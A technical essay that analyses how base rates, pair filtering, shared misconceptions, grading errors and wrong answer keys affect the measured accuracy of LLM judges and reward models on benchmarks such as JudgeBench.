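If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7, and 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 720 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, so 96% of its acceptances are right. It rejects 180 correct answers and 70 incorrect ones, so only 28% of its rejections are right. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

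| Base rate | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 28% | 79% |
| 50% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| 25% | 47% | 91% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 23% | 97% | 71% |

The judge's two rates are the same in every row, yet an answer it accepts is almost certainly right in the top row and probably wrong in the bottom row. The last column barely reflects this difference. The judge also scores highest in that column at a base rate of 90%, where accepting every answer would get more verdicts right (90%).

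Base rates differ between questions as well. In the invented exam used earlier, the generator is right 66% of the time overall, and 84% of this judge's acceptances would be right. On the easy questions the figure would be 98%, and on the hard ones 12%. (This assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same across questions, whereas in practice they vary with difficulty.)

The same arithmetic affects developers who use a judge to estimate a model's accuracy. This judge accepts 75% of answers when 90% are correct, and 35% when 10% are correct. It would therefore underrate a strong model and overrate a weak one, and a true gap of 80 points would appear as 40. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge shrinks every such gap by the same factor, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one. A developer who knows both rates can correct the estimate,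 as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

### Judges with the same pair accuracy

A pair test does not reveal the two rates separately, because pair accuracy is their average when a judge assesses each answer independently and breaks ties with a coin flip. The imaginary judge above and the other two judges in this table would all score 75%.

| Imaginary judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Pair accuracy | Acceptances right at a 10% base rate | Rejections right at a 90% base rate |
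|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.97 | 0.53 | 75% | 19% | 66% |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.70 | 75% | 23% | 28% |
| Strict | 0.53 | 0.97 | 75% | 66% | 19% |

The strict judge would be the better choice for finding rare correct answers among many failures. It would miss nearly half of the correct answers, but the answers it accepted would be right about three times as often as those the other judges accepted. The pair score does not reflect this advantage.

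Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, as the main measure of a judge. They also note that pairs balance the labels by construction, which makes plain accuracy suitable for pair tests. They want to compare how often different models misbehave, and balanced accuracy is a good guide for this because it determines how much a judge shrinks the gap between two models.

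One of their examples shows why a different use might need a different judge. Two judges examined 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The more sensitive judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The more cautious one caught 57% and cleared 92%. The sensitive judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, but only 32% of its flags were right, compared with 41% for the cautious judge. A team that has to investigate every flag might reasonably choose the cautious judge, unless missing a violation is much worse than a false alarm.

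### Choosing between two answers is easier than grading one

Even at a base rate of 50%, picking the better of two answers is easier than grading one. A reward model may give high scores to every answer on a familiar topic and low scores to every answer on an obscure one. This *offset* shifts both scores in a pair equally, so it cannot change which is higher. But it can raise a wrong answer's score above the acceptance threshold when that answer is graded alone.

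The usual training method does nothing to remove these offsets. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the predicted probability doesn't change. A reward model that learns only from pairs of answers to the same question therefore learns nothing about how scores should compare between questions.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that within each question the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the scores of incorrect answers follow the same distribution shifted down by 1.19. The difference between one score of each kind has a standard deviation of √2, so

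pair accuracy = Φ(1.19 / √2) = 0.80,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

To grade single answers, the developer puts a threshold halfway between the two averages, 0.595 from each. A score then falls on the correct side with probability Φ(0.595), or 72%. If offsets between questions also have a standard deviation of 1, the scores' total standard deviation rises to √2 and single-grade accuracy falls to Φ(0.595 / √2), or 66%. Doubling the offsets' standard deviation lowers it to 60%. Pair accuracy is 80% in all three cases.

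A reward model's acceptances are less reliable when fewer of the answers it judges are right. If only 10% were right, the reward model with 80% pair accuracy and 66% accuracy on single answers would be right in only 18% of its acceptances. A stricter threshold would raise that share but also reject more correct answers.

Preference Proxy Evaluations reports the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. When the two answers can come from different questions, offsets lower the area, which in the normal model above would be 0.72 instead of 0.80. But Frick and colleagues first rescale the 32 scores for each question to run from 0 to 1, which removes any offset exactly. Their figure therefore measures ranking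 within questions. It does not show how well one threshold would work across questions for a developer grading single answers, who has no other 31 scores to rescale against.

#### Offsets can also help

The normal model assumes that offsets are unrelated to correctness. In practice, judges often give higher scores on questions that the generator tends to get right, which helps them grade single answers.

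In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested a language-model judge on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix. The judge's average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. Its ROC area was 0.75 within single issues and 0.79 on attempts pooled from all the issues, where giving higher scores to easier issues could raise the result.

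*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a larger difference. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Keeping the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random.

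A pair test can understate or overstate a judge's ability to grade single answers. The mixed-outcome filter also removes many of the questions where offsets would help most. If a judge can tell that the generator nearly always gets a question right, it can grade most answers to it correctly without finding any errors.

#### Scores on a coarse scale

Separate grades also often tie, which makes them less useful for comparing two answers to the same question. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison tied in 3.9%. When ties count as half right, agreement with the reference was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparison.

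Offsets cannot explain this gap, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The gap probably arose because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so many answers of unequal quality got the same score. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison matched the reference 78.5% of the time. The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which somewhat inflates the absolute figures. The comparison still suggests that a judge that does well on a pair benchmark may do much worse in a system where it scores each answer separately.

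### What counts as chance on JudgeBench

Direct comparison also has a weakness, since a judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. JudgeBench counts it as an error if the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped, so a judge that guesses scores 50% only if it keeps its first choice, and 25% if it guesses again.

This affects how to read Tan and colleagues' claim that all the judges fine-tuned for the task, except Skywork's, "perform significantly below the random baseline". The eight judges it covers scored between 13.1% and 40.3%. Only PandaLM was clearly below 25%, the score expected from guessing afresh each time. Two versions of JudgeLM were close to it, at 25.1% and 26.9%, and the other five were well above it. Most of the eight did better than that kind of guessing, but worse than guessing once and keeping the same answer.

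The rule also affects how to interpret GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a bare prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. If a judge never declares a tie and its score is s, its average accuracy over the two orders is between s and (1 + s)/2. For GPT-4o, that range is 51% to 75%. Its accuracy would be 51% if its verdicts never depended on the order, and 75% if every error came from a verdict that changed when the order was swapped.

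JudgeBench doesn't swap the order of responses for reward models, so their scores are ordinary pair accuracies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both score 64.3%, but if Claude gave no tie verdicts, its average accuracy over the two orders would be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Claude may therefore be well ahead despite the equal scores. Average accuracy suits a developer who will show each pair to the judge only once, while one who needs dependable verdicts has good reason to count verdicts that change with the order as failures.

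### Judges at natural base rates

Studies of unfiltered output show more directly how judges behave when most answers are right. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The same 14 models had produced the feedback. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of it, from six of the models, and found about 7.5% invalid.

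Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time at this base rate, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. On balanced pairs, it would score about 60% by the coin-flip calculation above.

Of all the judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). By the same calculations, it would judge 82% of the unfiltered feedback correctly and score 69% on balanced pairs. The two tests would therefore rank Gemini and the more lenient judge in opposite orders. The balanced test is more informative here for catching bad feedback, because the lenient judge's high accuracy comes almost entirely from approving good feedback.

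The study covers one task, in which validity is partly a matter of opinion, and about 10% of the judges' outputs had missing or unusable labels. The models are also old, so the exact rates probably no longer hold for the strongest judges.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report an even worse result from a commercial product, a chat agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored the conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. Human reviewers then read the transcripts. They identified nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the gate had caught two. They confirmed 23 defects in another batch of 100 conversations, and the gate had caught none. Across batches, the gate caught an estimated 18% or so of the problems, though the batches count different things and the samples are small.

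However, the gate never used the judge's quality scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 125. The figure of one in five therefore measures a badly connected system and is little evidence of what the judge could detect.

The judge's notes were probably not very precise. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with at least one reader finding a defect in 16. If that 20% is typical, at most about a third of the notes can have been about conversations in which either reader would have found a defect. The rate in real use may be different, because the conversations were generated by a program and skewed towards difficult scenarios.

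A judge can reduce the number of correct results. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's agent solved 32.5% of issues with one attempt each. When a judge had to approve each attempt at a threshold of 0.5 before submission, the share fell to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

### Repeated sampling with a fallible judge

With more attempts available, a wrong rejection matters less because another correct answer may follow. Wrong acceptances become the main problem. Suppose a developer draws N answers to a question with success rate p and submits one at random from those that the judge accepts. Iyengar gives the probability that the submitted answer is right as

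(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the probability that a single answer is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The base-rate table above therefore also gives the upper limits for repeated sampling.

For the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.7, the ceiling at p = 0.1 is 23%. Twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct answer, but the submitted answer is right only 23% of the time, and more attempts hardly change that.

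Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this limit widely known when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They used the standard tests for each programming exercise in HumanEval and MBPP as the judge, and a larger set of hidden tests to establish which programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too many of their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong.

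They then set a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When that penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, where programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong. The experiments covered only coding, with tests written by people.

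*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of maths solutions with manual checking. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two, and harder benchmarks had more solutions that passed the automatic check but failed the manual one.

Iyengar repeated the coding analysis and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the HumanEval tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more errors among the accepted programs of weaker models. A weak model's wrong programs seldom pass, but it writes so many of them that they make up a larger share of the programs the tests accept.

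On 500 competition maths problems, a language-model judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of incorrect ones. A majority vote over nine such calls raised both figures slightly, to 95.5% and 53.4%, so it helped little. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, however, the same voting method improved the final result by up to 4.8 points.

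Pair accuracy is a poor guide to these ceilings. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy reached with very many samples depends on the ROC curve close to its starting point, where the judge accepts only its highest-scoring answers. Pair accuracy on a question is the area under the whole curve. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, without ranking them further, has a pair accuracy of 80%, the same as the reward model in the normal example. At a success rate of 0.1, this judge cannot exceed 31% accuracy, however many answers the developer draws. The reward model has no ceiling in theory, because the highest scores almost always belong to correct answers. *ROC-n-reroll* also proves that results with a few samples cannot generally predict results with many, so a best-of-N trial with few samples would not reliably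 tell these two judges apart either.

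## Which mistakes get into the pairs and which are left out

A pair benchmark includes a wrong answer only if the generator also got the same question right at least once. Its wrong answers are therefore a biased sample of the generator's mistakes. They include *unstable mistakes*, which the generator makes on only some attempts at a question, and leave out *consistent mistakes*, which it makes on every attempt.

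In the invented exam with 60% easy, 15% middling and 25% hard questions, the hard questions account for 69% of the generator's wrong answers but only 17% of the wrong answers in the benchmark. The easy questions account for 9% of the generator's wrong answers and 41% of those in the benchmark.

A wrong answer is left out when the other k − 1 attempts at its question also fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1). With five attempts, this removes 81% of the wrong answers to a hard question (p = 0.05), 6% for a medium one (p = 0.5) and almost none for an easy one. Over the whole exam, 58% of the generator's wrong answers never reach the benchmark. With 32 attempts, this falls to 14%, but mistakes on questions the generator can never answer are still left out, no matter how many attempts it makes.

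### Misconceptions and plain failures

A generator that fails a question five times may have given the same wrong answer each time or five different ones. A repeated answer suggests a misconception, caused for example by a trap in the wording or an error common in its training text. A judge trained on similar text may well share it. If most consistent mistakes are like this, the benchmark leaves out the mistakes judges are worst at catching, and its scores are too high.

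Five different wrong answers to the same question suggest that it is too hard for the generator. The generator may contradict itself, make basic arithmetic errors or stop without reaching a conclusion, and a judge can reject such an answer without knowing the right one. If most questions that the generator always gets wrong are like this, the benchmark leaves out mistakes that are easy to detect, and its scores are too low.

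The difference could be large. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers to the questions the filter keeps in the invented exam. If it rejects only 50% of the wrong answers to the discarded questions, its true negative rate over all the generator's mistakes is 58%. If it rejects 90% of those answers instead of 50%, the overall rate is 82%.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) supports the first view. It compares errors that a model repeats across many samples with errors that vary, and finds that four types of error detector all perform poorly on the repeated ones. It also finds that as models get larger, varying errors become much rarer, while repeated errors stay as common or increase. A mixed-outcome benchmark would therefore miss a larger share of the generator's mistakes when the generator is a larger model.

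The same work finds that repeated errors often differ between models, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal activations improves detection. So a different judge may still easily catch a mistake that the generator makes consistently.

It is less certain how much a different judge helps. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. This is close to a worst case, since a real judge also sees the steps behind an answer and can find a mistake in them.

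Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The tests covered 15 open models and mainly used simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

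The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces joint acceptance to 6.3%. A more accurate judge is therefore likely to help more than a judge from a different developer. However, the models in this study judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

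They also paired each false claim with its true opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Some shared errors came from models that accepted both claims. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks more like a shared misconception. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, errors of this second kind made up between 22% and 70% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. Only these errors would reliably make a judge choose the wrong answer in a pair, because a judge that accepts both answers still has to choose one and may guess right.

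### Judges that cannot answer the question

A judge's ability to catch a consistent mistake probably depends on whether it can answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered each question, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then acted as judges.

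The table shows how closely they agree with the experts on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On balanced pairs without ties, a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to 65% accuracy and 0.78 to 89%.

| Judge | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, human reference |
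|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly. The last column shows that the judges' agreement on these questions rose sharply when they saw a correct answer written by an expert, which suggests that they did worse mainly because they didn't know the answer. The answers they were judging might also have been harder to read or compare, but this seems to have been a minor factor.

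A judge can grade worse when it uses its own wrong answer as a reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. In a separate test across the five judges, references that people had deliberately made wrong lowered kappa from 0.46 to 0.21.

Unlike in JudgeBench, the two answers in each pair came from different models, and the judges were among those models. When GPT-4o had answered a question wrongly, the wrong answer in the pair it judged may have been its own. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grading single answers marked more wrong answers as correct when the answers were their own, so self-preference may account for some of the drop.

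These results suggest that the filter removes many of the questions on which a judge about as capable as the generator would do worst. A much stronger judge may find the same questions easy, so removing them could lower its score. The filter's effect on a ranking therefore depends partly on how many questions each judge can solve that the generator consistently gets wrong.

### How judges handle hard questions

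Zhou and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on difficulty. Their questions came from 12 benchmarks, of which eight cover maths, three reasoning and one general knowledge (MMLU-Pro). From each model's 64 answers to a question, the judges graded eight, four right and four wrong where possible. If a model had fewer than four right answers, the researchers filled the remaining places with wrong ones. Their sample therefore includes mistakes on questions that a model got wrong all 64 times, which a mixed-outcome filter would exclude.

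The ordinary judges' true negative rates showed no clear trend with difficulty, so on average they were about as good at rejecting wrong answers to hard questions as to easy ones. This is evidence against a large effect of difficulty in either direction, although shared misconceptions and obvious failures could be cancelling each other out.

By contrast, two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, rejected a larger share of the wrong answers on easier questions in all three subjects. A benchmark that underrepresents mistakes on hard questions would therefore overstate how many wrong answers such judges reject. This may be the more relevant result, since most leading judges now reason before they answer, but it rests on two models from one developer.

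None of these results isolates consistent mistakes, because a particular generator may sometimes solve a question that is hard on average. A direct test would take little extra work, since benchmark builders already have the discarded answers and the answer key. They could have judges grade individual wrong answers from both discarded and retained questions, then compare the true negative rates. Grading answers one at a time avoids the need to pair a wrong answer with a right one from another model, whose style might reveal which answer is right.

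The test would be more informative if it separated discarded questions where the generator repeats one wrong answer from those where its wrong answers vary, and recorded whether each judge could solve the question. If judges rarely rejected the repeated answers, especially on questions they couldn't solve themselves, that would suggest they share the generator's misconceptions. Frequent rejection of the varied answers would suggest that the generator simply failed on those questions.

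A panel of judges could not replace the answer key in such a test because the judges may share the misconception. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors produced a spurious significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of their comparisons. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes judges share.

### Mistakes from strong generators

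The generator's ability affected true negative rates more clearly than difficulty did. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on maths fell from 68% to 17% as generators got stronger. True positive rates were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

To find out why strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions. Stronger generators made fewer of these surface errors. In the examples the researchers examined by hand, a strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason coherently from that mistake, leaving few visible errors for a judge to notice.

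Weak generators can gain more from a judge than strong ones. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

When a strong generator supplies a benchmark's pairs, its mistakes are harder to detect, and the filter also selects harder questions. To see how these effects combine in the invented exam, suppose a judge accepts 98% of right answers to easy questions, 90% to medium ones and 75% to hard ones. It rejects 70% of the weaker generator's wrong answers and 40% of the stronger one's, whatever the difficulty. The stronger generator has success rates of 99%, 90% and 50% on the three groups, and both generators answer each question five times.

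| Generator | Right answers accepted, whole exam | Right answers accepted, benchmark | Wrong answers rejected | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 97% | 91% | 70% | 80% |
| Stronger | 93% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Pair accuracy is again the average of the benchmark's two rates. Of the 20-point fall, 5 points come from the harder mix of questions and 15 from mistakes that are harder to detect. The filter causes the 5-point part, but the harder mistakes would also affect the judge in ordinary use with the stronger generator. A low score on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects a real weakness in catching errors, though it overstates how often the judge would reject right answers.

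### Solving and judging

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better judges on average across all their questions, as JudgeBench's premise implies, but that the relationship changed with difficulty.

The relationship between solving ability and balanced accuracy was close to linear on questions with an average success rate of 0.4 to 0.5, where the correlation was above 0.9. In one group of hard maths problems, by contrast, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. At that level, being able to spot a subtle mistake matters more than being able to solve the problem.

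Solving accuracy and judging accuracy can have a linear relationship without being equal. In the middle group for maths, as solving accuracy rose from about 50% to 80%, balanced accuracy rose only from about 70% to 75%. The overall solving and judging figures for JudgeBench are much closer together. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of questions solved, followed by the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

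| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51 | 53 / 54 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 | 55 / 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62 | 62 / 66 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 | 65 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 / 56 | 63 / 54 | 68 / 70 | 67 / 50 | 58 / 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49 | 43 / 43 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 47 |

(The paper appears to have swapped Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths. The printed figures correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they are exchanged, as they are here.)

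All four models were better at judging than solving in maths, and the reverse in coding. These differences partly cancel in the totals. Claude, for example, judged ten fewer pairs correctly than it solved questions in coding, but nine more in the other three subjects combined, so its totals differ by one.

The prompt probably brings the scores closer too. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer first, which encourages it to pick whichever answer matches. Suppose a judge relies entirely on this method. Let q be the probability that its own answer is right, c the probability that a wrong answer of its own matches the wrong one in the pair, and g its average credit when its answer matches neither. Its score is then

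q + (1 − q)(1 − c)g.

If all of a judge's wrong answers match the wrong answer in the pair (c = 1), its score equals q, its solving accuracy. JudgeBench's scoring rule can also make the score equal q, even for a judge that never shares the generator's mistakes. If the judge always picks the first answer when neither matches its own, its choice changes when the order is swapped, so it gets no credit for those pairs (g = 0).

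This simple model fits knowledge and reasoning questions best, where short final answers are easy to compare and GPT-4o and Claude have similar scores for solving and judging. It cannot explain coding, where judging scores are lower than solving scores. Two correct programs may look different, so a judge cannot simply check which one matches its own solution.

Matching can also push a judge's accuracy below chance. Zhou and colleagues observed this on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options. A judge that always gets a three-option question wrong rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If the wrong options are equally likely, it accepts half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options it would be 44%, because two wrong answers would match less often.

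The filter is more likely to keep questions of middling difficulty, which may also contribute to the close match between solving and judging accuracy on JudgeBench, but only under some conditions. On very hard questions, solving accuracy can fall to zero while a guessing judge still gets some pairs right, so removing those questions brings the two figures closer. Suppose judge A from the earlier example solves questions at the weaker generator's success rates. The filter then narrows the gap between solving and judging from 42 points to 33 on the exam with 80% hard questions, but widens it from 9 points to 11 on the original, mostly easy exam.

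Of the four results, GPT-4o's is the least informative because GPT-4o was the generator. If k was 5, the filter kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly one to four times out of five, so its solving rate was likely to be near the middle. The filter did not constrain the other three models' solving rates in this way, so their results are better evidence of a link between solving and judging. But three models are too few to show how much of the match would remain on unfiltered questions.

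## Why wrong labels and lucky guesses collect in the retained pairs

The mixed-outcome filter depends on the program that marks the answers. If the program wrongly fails one of five correct answers to an easy question, the question looks mixed, and the benchmark gains a pair in which both answers are right. Even rare marking errors matter, because many questions are easy for a strong generator and there are few that it answers both rightly and wrongly.

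### Pairs with two correct answers

In an invented exam, the generator always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always fails 15%. It gives truly mixed answers to the other 15%, and nine in ten of those survive a filter with k = 5. The program wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, at random. The chance that it fails at least one of five correct answers is

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%.

Of 1,000 questions, 135 truly mixed ones and 34 always-right ones therefore survive. About 20% of the retained pairs contain two correct answers, although the program marks 99% of correct answers properly. (A few more such pairs come from the truly mixed questions, which would add about one point.)

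The table shows how this share changes with the number of answers and the generator's strength. The calculation uses a success rate of 0.62 on the mixed questions, which gives the nine-in-ten survival rate at k = 5.

| Generator | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 32 | k = 32, with 4 to 28 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (30% always right, 40% mixed) | 3% | 4% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Original (70% always right, 15% mixed) | 16% | 20% | 56% | 0.1% |
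| Stronger (85% always right, 7.5% mixed) | 32% | 38% | 76% | 0.3% |

Each extra answer gives the grading program another chance to make a mistake, while nearly all the questions that the generator really does answer both rightly and wrongly have already been kept. Drawing more answers therefore brings the mix of difficulty closer to that of the original exam but increases the share of pairs with wrong labels. A stronger generator increases that share further because it always answers more of the questions correctly and gives mixed answers to fewer.

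The last column applies the limits from Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations. Under these limits, a question that the generator always answers correctly is kept only if the program marks at least four of the 32 answers wrong, which almost never happens when the program's errors are random.

But real errors may cluster. Suppose the same 1% error rate comes entirely from 2% of the questions, where the program marks half of the correct answers wrong because it cannot read a certain notation. The share of pairs with two correct answers is about 9% at k = 5, less than half of what random errors produce. It stays at about 9% with 32 answers and the extra limits, because those questions look exactly like mixed questions.

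When both answers in a pair are correct but the program marked one wrong, a judge can only guess which one. In the original example, an otherwise perfect judge would get 90% of pairs right. Under JudgeBench's rule, it would score 80% if it correctly called those pairs ties. The score could also be too high if the answer marked wrong has a visible formatting fault and the judge learns to prefer tidy answers.

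### What JudgeBench's second checker catches

Tan and colleagues used a second checker, GPT-4o-mini, to keep correct answers from being marked wrong over formatting. The first checker looked for the chosen letter repeated five times. One GPT-4o answer chose the right option, I, but ended in "IIIIi", so the first checker marked it wrong. GPT-4o-mini accepted it, and the disagreement kept it out of the benchmark.

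The checkers agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions and 99.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The authors inspected the disagreements by hand and attributed them to formatting. If the first checker had worked alone and wrongly failed 2.3% of correct answers, 36% of the pairs in the invented exam would have contained two correct answers. At 0.5%, Claude's disagreement rate, the share would have been 11%, so the second check was useful for both models but more so for GPT-4o.

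Using a language model as the only checker would have been riskier. For *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, three experts reviewed the marks that a language model had given on two benchmarks. On one of them, 294 of 3,768 marks were wrong, and in 293 of those the model had rejected a correct answer. Sometimes the model ignored a correct answer because a cautious remark, such as "no exact date is given", came just after it. Such errors depend on how an answer is worded, so they could easily split a set of correct answers into apparent successes and failures.

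GPT-4o-mini had the answer key and checked only whether the response chose the option marked correct, so it could not detect a wrong key or a right option reached by bad reasoning.

### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong and the generator always gives the true answer, the program marks every answer wrong and the filter drops the question. The filter keeps the question only if the generator sometimes gives the keyed answer. The probability of keeping it follows the usual formula, with the chance of giving the keyed answer in place of the success rate.

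Suppose a question's answer key is wrong, and the generator gives the true answer 70% of the time, the keyed answer 20% of the time and some other wrong answer 10% of the time. With five samples, the question has a 67% chance of being retained. The answer labeled correct in its pair is then wrong. The other answer is true seven times in eight, which reverses the labels, and otherwise both answers are wrong. When the labels are reversed, a judge that picks the true answer is marked wrong.

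Filtering does not always make wrong keys more common. About 25% of the MMLU-Pro questions survived filtering with GPT-4o as the generator, so a wrongly keyed question was more likely than average to survive only if GPT-4o gave the keyed answer between about 6% and 94% of the time. The filter removes a wrongly keyed question when the generator is consistently right and keeps it when the generator gives the keyed answer only some of the time, which may happen if it has partly memorised the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found models giving the keyed answer to faulty questions in MMLU, on which MMLU-Pro is based, and suggested memorisation as one explanation.

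*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes at least one wrong answer key that JudgeBench inherited from MMLU-Pro. The question is how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's key gives 198.7. MMLU-Pro's makers introduced the error when they converted the problem to a ten-option format. GPT-4o answered 198.7 in one response and 202.7 in another. Both are wrong, but JudgeBench labels 198.7 correct.

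Many other wrong keys probably end up among the discarded questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Opus had doubted. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong but at least eight gave the same answer. Both reviewers rejected the key on 59 of these (63%). The audit relied on models, which may share a misconception, so some of those keys could be right.

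When a generator keeps repeating a "wrong" answer, the cause may be an error in the answer key rather than a misconception. Anyone who tests judges on the discarded answers should check the keys first, or judges will lose credit for accepting correct answers.

### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer can also come from a guess. On a ten-option question, a generator that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, so the question passes a five-sample filter 41% of the time. If the generator can rule out seven options and guesses among the other three, the question passes 86% of the time. JudgeBench prompts the generator to "take your best guess" if it cannot determine the answer.

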